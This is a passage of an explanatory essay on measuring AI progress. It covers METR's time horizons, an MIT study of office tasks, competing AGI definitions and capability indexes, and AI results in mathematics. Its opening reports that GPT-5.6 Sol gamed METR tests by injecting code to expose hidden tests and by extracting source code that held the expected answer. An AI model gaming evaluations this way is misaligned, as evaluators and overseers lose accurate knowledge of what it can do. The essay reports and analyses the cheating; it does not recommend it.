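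In June 2026 the result for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol came to depend almost entirely on how METR treated cheating. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with its standard agent program. In some attempts it slipped code into its intermediate submissions to expose hidden tests, and in one task it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. METR (2026) calculated three horizons:

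| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | more than 270 hours | |

The upper end of the second interval is more than five years of full-time work. METR does not consider any of the three values robust. It judged from other benchmarks and the long-term trend that Sol was not far ahead of its rivals. OpenAI had the right to review METR's account before publication, though METR says it changed no conclusions as a result.

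METR released a new version of the measure on 20 November 2026, adding much longer and more open-ended tasks. The title of its report describes capabilities relevant to AI research as improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in *MIT Technology Review*, some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but models are weaker at judgement than at coding. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Longer tasks can improve measurement at the top of the old scale, but judgement is harder to include because people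 may disagree about whether an attempt succeeded.

### Crashing waves and rising tides

METR's curve implies that longer tasks are substantially harder for AI. In a study that first appeared in April 2026, Mertens and colleagues at MIT's FutureTech research group tested whether this holds across ordinary office work. They contrast two pictures of automation. In "crashing waves", AI quickly goes from nearly always failing at tasks of a certain length to nearly always succeeding at them. In "rising tides", AI improves gradually at short and long tasks together.

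They started from O\*NET, the occupational database that OpenAI also used for GDPval, and had GPT-4 pick out the tasks on which a language model might save at least 10% of the time. They wrote 12,078 examples of the resulting 6,648 tasks, and five of 41 language models answered each example. People with experience of the work estimated how long each example would take and rated every answer from 1 to 9, as a hypothetical manager would. A 7 means the answer is minimally sufficient and usable without edits, an 8 that it is as good as an average worker's, and a 9 that it is superior.

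Across all the models, 60% of answers scored at least 7, 49.7% at least 8, and 27% got a 9. These figures include small and older models. Success varied by field, from 49.8% in legal work to 69% in installation, maintenance and repair, where the study covered only tasks with a substantial written part.

Mertens and colleagues found that task length made much less difference to success than it does in METR's data. A tenfold increase in length lowered a 60% success rate by only 6.6 percentage points, to about 53%. On the curve for Claude Opus 4.5 worked out above, the same increase would lower it to about 28%. In roughly half of the job families, they found no statistically significant link between length and success.

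A time horizon is a poor summary of a curve this flat. Their equation for minimally sufficient answers puts the log-odds of success (the logarithm of the ratio of successes to failures) at 1.02 − 0.27 log<sub>10</sub>(t), and the fitted values imply that t is in minutes. The predicted success rate falls to 80% at less than three seconds and to 50% at about 100 hours, so neither number would help anyone decide which tasks to give a model.

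The flat curve also means that the two research groups' similar doubling times describe quite different rates of improvement. Mertens and colleagues estimate that the length of task models can do at a given success rate doubles every 2.7 months, close to METR's 89 days. But on the Mertens curve, a doubling in task length corresponds to a difference of only about two percentage points in success, compared with about ten on Opus 4.5's curve around the 50% mark. Between the second quarter of 2024 and the third quarter of 2025, the best models' success on tasks of about an hour and a half rose steadily from roughly 60% to more than 70%.

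### What each picture would mean for workers

If AI progress came in crashing waves, AI might fail at almost all day-long tasks one year and do most of them soon afterwards. Moving to longer assignments would protect a worker for a while, and AI's poor record today would be little help in predicting its performance next year. With a rising tide, longer assignments offer hardly any protection, but workers and governments can see the change coming. Mertens and colleagues project that by 2030 models will do 88% to 97% of the tasks in their data at a minimally sufficient standard, and 78% to 91% at a superior one. They call this an upper bound because it assumes that progress continues at its recent pace.

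Even by METR's numbers, AI's success rate on a given task rises fairly slowly. On Opus 4.5's curve, going from 20% to 80% success takes about 6.8 doublings of the time horizon. If later models' curves have the same slope, that rise would take 20 months at METR's fastest doubling time and more than three and a half years at its slowest. Even 20 months is long enough for a worker to notice the change, though it leaves little time to retrain.

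Differences in the tasks probably explain much of the conflict. A language model can answer most of the MIT tasks in a single piece of text. METR's long tasks involve many dependent steps, such as debugging a system in which each repair exposes another fault, and one mistake can make the final program fail its tests. The MIT team also removed tasks that GPT-4 rated as offering little scope for saving time, which could have excluded many of those where models fail. Even within software, the link between length and success is not universal. One of METR's lead authors, writing for METR (2026) about the measure's limits, notes that on SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, the price of a job did not predict whether a model succeeded, and that he still doesn't know why.

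Grading may explain some of the rest. An experienced worker reading a long answer can miss an error that an automatic test would catch, which would inflate models' scores most on long tasks. A low pass mark is a less likely explanation, since the MIT curve was even flatter when only a 9 counted as success. Automatic tests can also overstate performance. METR found that agents did substantially worse when it judged their work as a whole instead of relying on the tests.

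The MIT durations are also workers' estimates, and errors in them would flatten the curve. In a simple regression, errors with the same variance as the true values halve the slope. METR's slope is about five times as steep as MIT's, so errors could explain the whole difference only if their variance were about four times that of the true (logarithmic) times. Errors that large seem unlikely. Both results can be right, since the curve may be steep for long chains of technical work and flat for written answers, and neither is a good basis for predicting automation in the other kind of work.

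### Reliability, other kinds of work and familiarity

After METR published its result for Claude Mythos Preview, Marcus objected in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that a graph of 50% success "does not address reliable performance". METR's author agrees that some work is worth automating only if the success rate is above 98%, but METR can't measure success rates that high with its present tasks. The formula above would give Opus 4.5 a 99% horizon of about seven seconds, but almost no evidence supports that number. METR's author estimates that a proper measurement would require about 300 varied tasks at each length.

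How much Marcus's objection matters depends on how long it takes to check the AI's work, which also affected GDPval's estimates of time saved. At 50% success, trying the AI first saves a person time only if checking takes less than half as long as doing the task, and it may not be worth the risk if a mistake could harm a patient. The length of tasks AI can complete with 80% success has followed much the same growth trend as the length at 50%. This counters Marcus's objection as it applies to the direction of progress, but it doesn't show that today's systems are dependable.

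Software tasks are not representative of all work either. METR found that horizons in other fields also grew exponentially but differed greatly in length. Horizons in mathematics were close to those in software, while horizons for using a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because the models' visual perception was poor. METR's author puts Claude 4.5 Sonnet's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. With this much variation, a single horizon for "AI" is hard to interpret without knowing which tasks it covers.

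The human times also come from contractors who start each task without knowing the project. METR compares them to new hires or freelancers, and staff who know the code can be much faster. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin calls METR's sample of people exceedingly small and biased, and its tasks unrealistic. METR has acknowledged that its tasks are cleaner than real work and that AI did worse on the messier ones. A biased sample of people would shift all the horizons up or down, but it would not change the doubling time if the bias were the same at every task length.

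The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, tries to measure the gap using AI companies' published figures on their own research. He estimates that the 80% success horizon on real tasks is about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure for unclear requests and faulty tools. Extrapolating METR's trend to current models gives horizons 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. He reports estimates that familiarity with a field can make an expert up to ten times faster, which would still leave a three- or fourfold gap to be explained by messier tasks and other differences. Part of the gap could come from the extrapolation, which predicts horizons from a general capabilities index, but METR's measured 80% horizon for Mythos Preview, about four hours, is still 15 times the OpenAI figure. Epoch AI, which maintains that index,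 found a similar shortfall on its own staff's work in November, when none of six leading models met its standard for an employee (Hong 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*).

### Why a time horizon does not date AGI

Kwa and colleagues predicted in 2025 that, if their results carried over to real software work, AI would be able to automate many month-long software tasks within five years. Turning this software forecast into a date for AGI requires choosing the horizon that counts as AGI, which METR's data don't determine. METR's tasks are all self-contained, whereas most month-long projects involve other people, so a one-month horizon may not be enough, even though few people work longer than that without feedback. A METR author asks whether an AI with a three-year horizon could replace a person who gets a manager's usual feedback on a three-year project, or could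 do the project with no supervision at all. METR's tasks can't settle this, because none includes repeated exchanges with a person.

Another approach is to treat an AGI's horizon as infinite, because it would have no limit on task length. A horizon that doubles at a constant rate never becomes infinite, so the doublings would have to speed up, and the date depends heavily on how much they do. If the next doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the horizon becomes infinite after 40 months. If each takes 5% less, it takes 80 months. METR's data aren't precise enough to distinguish between such similar rates. In a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, a research group, changing the assumption about how doublings speed up moves the predicted arrival of the first AI able to automate coding from 2028 to 2050.

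## When is a system human-level if it is strong at some tasks and weak at others?

METR estimates that the same generation of AI models could handle hours of programming but only about two minutes of making coffee. Researchers call this a jagged profile, meaning ability far above human level at some tasks and far below it at others. Judging whether such a system is human-level requires combining many comparisons into one verdict, which can depend on how they are combined.

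Suppose a system is at the 99th percentile of adults in nine abilities and at the 1st in a tenth. Its average percentile is 89, so it is well above human level if we average the abilities, but it falls short if we require at least the median in every one. An employer who can give the tenth kind of work to somebody else will care more about the average, while one who wants to leave the system unsupervised will care about the weakest ability.

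### How many people would pass

"Human-level at everything" is a demanding requirement even for people. If ten abilities were independent, only one person in 1,024 would reach the median or above in all ten. The chance of reaching the 90th percentile or above in all ten would be 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion, so there would probably be at most one such person alive.

Human abilities are correlated, so all-rounders are more common than they would be if abilities were independent. Krakauer (2026) reports in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* that across many sets of cognitive tests, a single statistical factor typically accounts for 40% to 60% of the variation in people's scores. Suppose ten abilities each follow a bell curve and every pair has a correlation of 0.5, so that the main factor accounts for 55% of the variation. About one person in 620 would then be at or above the 90th percentile in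 all ten. Across Krakauer's range, the figure runs from about one in 5,000 to one in 370. For the 99th percentile, a correlation of 0.5 gives about one in 100,000.

Requiring an AI system to reach the human median in every ability is a demanding standard too. With the same correlation, only one adult in eleven is at or above the median in all ten abilities, so most adults would fail it.

### "Levels of AGI"

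In 2023 Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed "Levels of AGI", a scheme that rates systems on performance and generality. According to *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), a "Competent" AGI performs at the 50th percentile of skilled adults across most tasks, an "Expert" at the 90th and a "Virtuoso" at the 99th, while a "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone. The scheme rates narrow systems separately, so the Go-playing program AlphaGo is a Virtuoso in its one domain. It rated the general-purpose systems of about 2024 as "Emerging", the level below Competent. But *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) lists the best language models of that time as Competent at some tasks, such as short essays and simple coding.

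Under a "most tasks" standard, a system's rating depends on how many tasks it does well enough, not on its average or worst score. A system could do very badly at 49% of tasks and still be rated Competent if it reached the median on the other 51%. The rating therefore depends on how the tasks are listed. Splitting programming into twenty tasks would raise a language model's rating, and adding twenty household chores would lower it, with no change in the model.

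If "skilled adults" means people who have the skill being tested, the comparison group changes with the task, from translators to accountants to electricians. No one matches the median practitioner in most skilled occupations, so by this standard no human would be a Competent general intelligence. The expert estimate for MMLU has the same problem because it also combines the abilities of different people.

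*Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel's objection that the scheme treats every system as either narrow or general. They propose five degrees of generality, based on how many tasks a system has mastered and how varied those tasks are. This suits current models better, because they can do far more than AlphaGo could but still have large gaps.

### DeepMind's cognitive profile

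*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a later DeepMind proposal, divides human cognition into ten faculties but gives no verdict on whether a system with uneven abilities is human-level. Eight of the faculties are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and controlling one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the basic ones.

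The procedure has three stages:

1. Evaluators give the AI system a range of tasks for each faculty. The tasks should be private, so that the system can't have seen them in training, and an independent party should check them.
2. A large sample of people does the same tasks with the same instructions and tools. The sample should represent the adult population with at least an upper secondary education, equivalent to finishing high school in the United States.
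3. For each faculty, evaluators calculate the percentage of the sample that the system outperforms. The ten percentages make up its profile.

This reference group is much better defined than "skilled adults", and the same people supply all ten baselines. But Burnell and colleagues have not yet profiled any real system. They show three invented profiles, and say that four of the ten faculties (metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition) lack good tests. Critics think some of these are among AI's weakest abilities.

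A profile also only partly solves the problem of combining scores, because each faculty still gets one number. According to Burnell and colleagues, the simplest way to produce that number is to aggregate the scores on all the tasks within the faculty. A system that remembers facts perfectly but forgets every conversation could then look average at memory.

Burnell and colleagues write that a system above the median in all ten faculties can match the cognitive capabilities of at least 50% of the sample. That is true of each faculty separately, but the people it beats at reasoning are not all the same people it beats at social cognition. With the correlation of 0.5 used above, if a system were exactly at every median, about 9% of people would be worse than it in all ten faculties, another 9% would be better in all ten, and the other 82% would each be better in some and worse in others.

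They also want evaluators to test the whole system, including its built-in tools, since that is what people use. They acknowledge that a model's apparent intelligence then depends on the software around it, as when GPT-6 Astra got two very different scores on ARC-AGI-3.

### A score out of 100

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) scores each system with a single number. It defines AGI as a system whose thinking is at least as versatile and proficient as a well-educated adult's. The paper draws ten domains of ability from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human intelligence that psychologists built from a century of test results. Each domain is worth 10 points, and a score of 100% means AGI.

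| Domain (10 points each) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

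The paper scored only these two models, so it doesn't show where the models of late 2026 stand. The scores for each domain are more informative than the total. GPT-5 got full marks in two domains and zero in long-term memory storage, which covers tasks such as recalling a story after a delay or sticking to a user's corrections over time.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects to the averaging. An average allows full marks in mathematics to make up for having no memory, whereas in people, he argues, abilities depend on one another and a severe deficit in one impairs the whole. He uses a family of averages with an adjustable exponent p:

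M<sub>p</sub> = ((s₁<sup>p</sup> + … + s₁₀<sup>p</sup>)/10)<sup>1/p</sup>

Here each s is the score in one domain. With p = 1 the formula gives the ordinary average, and lower values of p give more influence to the weakest domains. As p approaches 0, the formula becomes the geometric mean, which is the tenth root of the product of the ten scores. Fourati's measure averages the results for every p from −1 to 1. On this measure, GPT-4 scores 7% and GPT-5 scores 24%, though he puts GPT-5's ordinary average at 58%.

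Some of these numbers depend on how Fourati handles zeros. A single zero makes the geometric mean zero, so he replaces zeros with one millionth, which gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16%. Replacing them with 1% would give the same model about 39%. His measure also heavily penalizes a single missing ability. A system with full marks in nine domains and zero in the tenth would have an ordinary average of 90% but score only about 38%. In support of the measure, he says his 24% is close to GPT-5's 10% to 18% on ARC-AGI-2. But a match between two models' scores and two benchmarks is weak evidence, and GPT-5.6 passed 90% on ARC-AGI-2 within a year.

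His criticism is fair if people read 57% as meaning that GPT-5 is 57% of the way to AGI. It applies less to the definition of AGI, because a system needs full marks in every domain to reach 100%. Hendrycks and colleagues in effect use an average to track progress and a score of 100% to decide whether AGI has arrived.

More basically, human tests may not measure the same thing in a machine. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) says this approach has a precise reference group and well-established tests, but that standardizing a test for people doesn't guarantee it is valid for AI. For example, repeating a long list of digits is a sign of good working memory in people, but a language model has the list in front of it as text.

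### Putting many benchmarks on one scale

Unlike the three DeepMind and psychometric schemes, which start from a list of human abilities, a capabilities index starts from whatever benchmarks AI companies and researchers have run. The best known is Epoch AI's, which Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) developed in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*. They did so because a benchmark can't separate two bad models that both score 0% or two good ones that both score 100%, and because few models have been tested on all the same benchmarks.

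Their solution comes from item-response theory, the branch of statistics that exam boards use to compare candidates who sat different papers. It estimates every model's ability and every benchmark's difficulty together, from a curve of this form:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−a(C − D)</sup>)

C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%.

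Suppose a is 1 for two benchmarks, and model A scores 50% on the first and 12% on the second. The second benchmark must then be about two units harder. If model B scores 50% on the second, it must be about two units more able than model A, and the formula predicts that it would score 88% on the first, even if it has never been tested on it. With hundreds of scores, no set of values will fit them all exactly, so a program finds the values of C, D and a that fit best.

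Epoch's scores have arbitrary units. According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), Epoch takes each model's best result on each benchmark and sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. A score of 150 therefore doesn't mean 50% above any human level. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* describes the arbitrary units as a drawback of combining so many benchmarks, since a time horizon can be interpreted in hours.

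The ranking seems sound. *Messier* (2026) fitted a simpler version of the formula to a separate collection of test results and got nearly the same order for 74 models. Krakauer found that one factor accounted for 90% of the variation among 19 models on five benchmarks, far more than one factor does in people. That figure is inflated because newer models are better than older ones at almost everything. He also found that the factor's share on four benchmarks fell from 92% to 64% after models trained to reason at length appeared in late 2024. The later figure comes from only four models, and with so few, the main factor must account for at least a third of the variation whatever the data.

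Models' scores can share a strong common factor even if their abilities are uneven by human standards. If every model is good at chemistry and poor at judging how objects will fall, and each new model is a little better at both, scores on the two tasks will be almost perfectly correlated. One number can then rank the models and still be a poor guide to how any of them compares with a person.

### People on the index

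In early 2026, General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise* attempted to compare AI models with groups of people. The lab collected published human scores and treated each group as another model in the calculation. The results use the original paper's scale, on which GPT-5 scores 2.81.

| Human group | Estimated ability | Nearest comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Average human (mostly crowd workers) | 0.55 | Overtaken by the best models in late 2022 |
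| Skilled generalist (for example, a PhD in another field) | 1.54 | Just below Claude 3 Opus |
| Domain expert | 2.54 | Equal to Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| Committee of domain experts | 2.97 | Above GPT-5 |
| Top performer | 4.53 | Well above GPT-5 |

The lab gets this ladder only by leaving out the eight of the 38 benchmarks that are easy for people but have been hard for AI. With all 38 included, the average human ranked above the domain experts. This is because crowd workers had mostly taken common-sense tests, while the experts had mostly taken hard science tests. The crowd workers scored very well on questions that the formula counted as difficult because models failed them. The lab kept the technical and scientific benchmarks, where roughly the same questions are difficult for people and AI, so the ladder describes only that kind of question.

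The human data are also very thin, with between two and four scores for most groups. The skilled generalists' 40% on hard mathematics problems came from one computer science student who didn't especially like mathematics. The 90% for top performers came from one person who had won three International Mathematical Olympiad gold medals. The lab's next version reclassified that person as a domain expert and moved the 89.8% estimate for MMLU from "domain expert" down to "high school top performer". Skilled generalists also scored 22% on GPQA Diamond, below the 25% expected from guessing, which reflects how its makers selected the questions.

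A reader objected that average people and experts still have jobs. The lab replied that its claim is about closed-ended test questions, and that experts who took those tests did worse than the models.

In its follow-up, *A Four Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), the lab replaced its single scale with estimates of four abilities, because one scale cannot rank most people above models on visual puzzles and below them on graduate science. As of late August, just before GPT-6 Astra came out, the best models were above every human group on scientific knowledge and reasoning. They were about level with skilled generalists on long agentic tasks. On fluid intelligence, tested with abstract puzzles, they were probably above the average person and below the experts. People were ahead on older question-answering tests, but only because nobody had run those tests on recent models.

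The result for puzzles is only probable. In six of its ten runs, the lab's calculation gave the result above. The other four runs fit the scores equally well but put the best models below the average person. The lab had scores for only 6% of the possible combinations of test-taker and benchmark, so it had to add assumptions. One was that experts are at least as good as generalists at every skill, which rules out jagged human experts.

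### Nobody excels at everything

Four professors at the University of California San Diego think all of this sets the wrong standard. In a comment in *Nature* in February 2026, the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and his colleagues Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argued that current language models already have general intelligence at a human level. In a university article on the comment, Erika Johnson sets out their reasoning, which runs roughly as follows:

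1. General intelligence consists of breadth (ability in many domains) and depth (strong performance within them).
2. Individual people have it.
3. No individual is free of error or can do every cognitive task, so general intelligence can't require either.
4. It can't require a human-like mind or superhuman ability either.
5. People judge each other's intelligence by behaviour, so they should judge machines the same way.
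6. Language models hold conversations that pass for human, win gold medals at olympiads and solve PhD-level problems in several fields, which is more than anyone asks of a person.

Step 3 is a strong objection to the strictest rules. If only one adult in 620 reaches the 90th percentile in all ten abilities, and only about one in eleven reaches the median in all of them, then some below-average abilities can't by themselves disqualify a system from being human-level. Step 3 also rules out the composite expert in "Levels of AGI" as a standard.

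But people who are weak at something rarely lack the ability completely. A person at the 10th percentile for memory still remembers yesterday's meeting and can learn the way to a new office. Nearly every adult has at least some of all ten abilities that Hendrycks and colleagues list, whereas GPT-5 scored zero on one of them. Human unevenness suggests that a human-level system may be mediocre at several things, but not that it may entirely lack an ability almost everybody has.

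The comment makes this harder to avoid by starting from a definition of a system "that can do almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do". Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* presents the discussion that followed among philosophers. Daniel Story noticed that when critics point to tasks that need a body, the comment calls the requirement an anthropocentric bias, although its own definition uses humans as the measure. Chen and colleagues reply to the critics that Stephen Hawking's disability didn't reduce his intelligence. That is a good reason to leave out motor skills, but not to leave out memory or learning, which Hawking had.

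Step 5 drew the most criticism. Tim Maudlin argued that behaviour is good evidence of intelligence in people partly because observers know that other people have brains like their own. A huge look-up table could produce the same answers with no intelligence. Vannacci (2026) added in *AI and the human mind*, a reply in *Nature*, that the known mechanism of a language model is enough to explain what it does. But if a known mechanism were enough to rule out intelligence, a complete neuroscience would rule it out in people too. Bergen also disputes that the mechanism is well understood, telling Johnson that researchers lack a detailed account of how the models' abilities emerged. This dispute is about whether a model has real intelligence, but a system without it could still match people at every task.

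### Whether a missing ability is decisive

In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Marcus, Walter Quattrociocchi and Valerio Capraro accuse Chen and colleagues of redefining AGI. They say the term originally meant flexible competence in unfamiliar situations, which good benchmark scores don't establish. They describe an experiment in which people and language models rated the reliability of news sources. The final ratings often agreed, but when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to hold back while the models tended to answer confidently. A benchmark that checked only the final ratings would have missed this difference.

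Marcus also co-wrote *A Definition of AGI*, which requires a system to have every ability. Some of the trio's other evidence is out of date. They treat AI's mathematical results as limited to isolated Erdős problems, but they wrote before the autumn's much larger claims. They also cite a 2025 estimate of AI's economic effects, which depend on how quickly firms adopt the technology as well as on what it can do.

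Learning is a better test of whether a gap matters. Margondai and colleagues report that children meet fewer than 100 million words by the age of 13, while language models train on a thousand to ten thousand times as many, and that models tend to lose old skills when trained on new ones. Chen and colleagues answer the first point by arguing that a chess master who took ten years to reach that standard is as good as one who took a single year. This is true of a fixed skill but not of work that keeps changing, because an employee who needs ten years to learn each new procedure is of little use, however well they eventually perform it.

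A defender can also point to people with the same gap. David Duffy, commenting on Daily Nous, compared language models to patients with Korsakoff's syndrome, who can't form new memories, and said he didn't think such deficits meant someone lacked general intelligence. He seems right about intelligence. But such patients usually need other people to organise their lives, so the example supports the critics if "human-level" means that a system can do a person's work alone.

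The size of the gap also depends on whether evaluators test the model alone or the whole product. A model with frozen parameters stores nothing between conversations, but a product that keeps notes and reads them back might pass some of the memory tests. Burnell and colleagues would count the notes because they are part of the system. That does not settle whether notes can substitute for lasting learning, or whether developers can add lasting learning itself.

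### Whether "level" is the right word

Some critics reject the question. *Turing cycles* (2026), a blog post about the *Nature* comment, concludes that the bigger problem is asking it at all. Romero and colleagues warn that human baselines can make it seem that a standard human capability exists, and they trace blurry concepts such as human-level machine intelligence and AGI to that mistake. Krakauer prefers to talk about the "dimension of intelligence", which allows people, animals and machines to be competent in different parts of a larger space.

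"Human-level" has a clear meaning when a system is above a stated group of people in every ability, or below them in every ability, because every way of averaging then gives the same answer. When the system is above them in some abilities and below them in others, somebody has to choose how much each ability counts, and no experiment could show which weighting is correct. *A Definition of AGI* gives GPT-5 a total of 57%, which would fall to about 52% if storing long-term memories counted double.

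People are also better at some tasks than others, but schools and employers still find general levels of ability somewhat useful because human abilities are correlated. A candidate who passes a hard law exam can almost certainly follow a conversation, remember a client and notice an obvious absurdity, so nobody tests for those things. Language models lack this correlation, so when one passes the same exam, evaluators still have to test each of the other abilities separately.

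## Can generative models go beyond what people can do?

A language model first learns to predict the next word of text that people wrote, which suggests that its ability should level off near theirs. Let p be the probability of each way a human writer might continue a passage, and let q be the model's probabilities. Training lowers a quantity called cross-entropy, which is lowest when q equals p. A perfectly trained model would therefore answer a question correctly exactly as often as the people it learned from, and make their mistakes at the same rates. More data and larger networks would only bring q closer to p.

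Prompting doesn't obviously get around this. Asking for an answer in the style of a leading cardiologist shifts the model towards imitating better writers, but the data can't include examples of what someone better than every cardiologist would write. For a while, results in mathematics fitted this argument. As late as May 2026, *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?* (Castelvecchi, 2026) described AI systems as still mostly "rehashing" techniques from the existing literature.

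The reasoning is sound for a model that learns only by imitation and gives one answer drawn at random from q, but current systems don't work that way.

### Cancelling individual mistakes

A generative model can outperform the people who supplied its data just by choosing the most probable answer instead of a random one. If 40% of players find the best move in a chess position and the other 60% are scattered across a dozen different errors, a model that picks the most common move will play the best one, even though most of the players didn't.

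Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Transcendence* by training language models on records of online chess games. They limited each model to games by players below a certain rating. They set the sampling temperature, which controls how random a model's choices are, so low that the model nearly always played its most probable move. The model trained on players rated up to 1,000 and the one trained on players rated up to 1,300 both played at about 1,500. A player rated 1,500 has an expected score of about 95% against a player rated 1,000.

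A third model, trained on games by players rated up to 1,500, did not surpass them. The researchers suspect that those games were less varied, so fewer mistakes cancelled out. The method also fails when most people share a misconception, because the most common answer is then wrong.

A model can also combine knowledge that no single person has. For example, a model trained on the writing of both lawyers and cardiologists can apply a fact from one field to a problem in the other. This could let it surpass every individual without going beyond what humanity collectively knows.

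### Learning from answers that a program can check

Reinforcement learning removes human writing as the target. In its simplest form for language models, it has four steps:

1. The model attempts the same problem many times.
2. A program checks each attempt, for example by comparing a number with the known answer, running the code or verifying a proof.
3. Each attempt receives a weight equal to its own score minus the average score. If two of 16 attempts are right, the average is 0.125, so the right ones get +0.875 and the wrong ones −0.125.
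4. Training makes the steps in positively weighted attempts more likely and the others less likely, and the process repeats on new problems.

Training that rewards correct answers gives a model as much reward for a correct method no person has written down as for one from a textbook. In Go, this kind of training had already produced a system stronger than the best human players. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, published in 2017, learned the game from the rules alone by playing against itself, then won 100 games to none against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol.

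If all 16 attempts fail, however, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing. The argument for a ceiling, that reinforcement only makes a model reliable at things it could already do occasionally, is therefore partly right for a single problem. But over many rounds, skills learned on easier problems can raise the chance of success on harder ones above zero. The checker also has to be sound, because training rewards whatever passes it.

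Developers can also devote far more computation to one problem than a person could devote thought. If each independent attempt has a 1% chance of success, at least one of 500 attempts will succeed with probability 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 99%. This helps only if a person or program can identify a successful attempt. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) describes how the physicist Venkatesa Chandrasekaran, who also works at OpenAI, used about 400 million tokens (words or pieces of words) working with GPT-6 Astra on a theory of quantum gravity. Reading that much text at an ordinary speed would take a person roughly ten working years. The resulting 83-page preprint is still unverified and contested, since no program can check whether a theory of gravity is true.

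### From exam problems to open problems

Mathematics is a good test because a computer can check both final answers and complete proofs. Tier 4, the hardest level of Epoch AI's FrontierMath benchmark, consists of research-level problems. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that the best score was about 5% when the tier launched in July 2025. In June 2026, Epoch released a corrected set of 43 problems after finding errors in 42% of the problems across the whole benchmark. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the corrected set in September and then solved the one problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated.

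That was a very fast rise, even allowing for the corrections. But the people who set these problems know the answers, so a perfect score can't show that a model has gone beyond all of them. Solving open problems could show that, and the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left more than a thousand, of widely varying difficulty. Feng, Trinh and colleagues ran a Google system on 700 that a public database listed as open (*Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, January 2026). They settled 13, but eight of those already had solutions in the literature. The other five, less than 1% of the 700, appeared to be new.

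By May the results were harder to dismiss as rehashing. Physics World reports that a language model solved an Erdős problem that mathematicians had failed to solve for 60 years. They had followed Erdős in treating it as a question about probability, but the model started from a different place and found a correct proof less than a page long. OpenAI also announced that AI had disproved Erdős's planar unit distance conjecture, which concerns how often the same distance can occur among points on a plane.

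In August an unreleased version of Claude attempted the Riemann hypothesis and failed, but made progress on a related question. The zeros of the zeta function govern how evenly the prime numbers are spread, and the hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is that all of them have a real part of exactly 1/2, apart from a known set at the negative even integers. Mathematicians had proved this for at least 41.6% of the zeros, and Anthropic reported that Claude had raised the figure to 67.2%. Scientific American judged that the hypothesis itself was "no closer to being solved" than a week earlier.

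In September, OpenAI claimed that Astra had resolved or made substantial progress on decades-old problems in several fields, including coding theory and lattice cryptography, according to Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026). The company also announced that an internal model had shown that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can predict infinite speeds. Scientific American reports that the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster accused OpenAI of taking up the problem after learning of a method that he and Levent Alpöge were using. OpenAI denied this. The dispute over credit bears on how much of the idea came from the AI.

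### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Alpöge announced that he and Claude had a proof. He posted a four-page note and about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof, but no readable paper.

The proof is based on one that Sergei Stepanov published in 1969 for a similar statement in a simpler setting. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* explains that Stepanov's method relies on a technique from calculus that doesn't work for whole numbers. Alpöge replaces that technique with a chain of transformations called theta lifts, each of which accomplishes part of what it did in Stepanov's proof. In his note, Alpöge credits Claude with suggesting the length of the chain. For a weighted count of primes and their powers up to X, the chain needs √X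 links, so a count up to one million needs a thousand.

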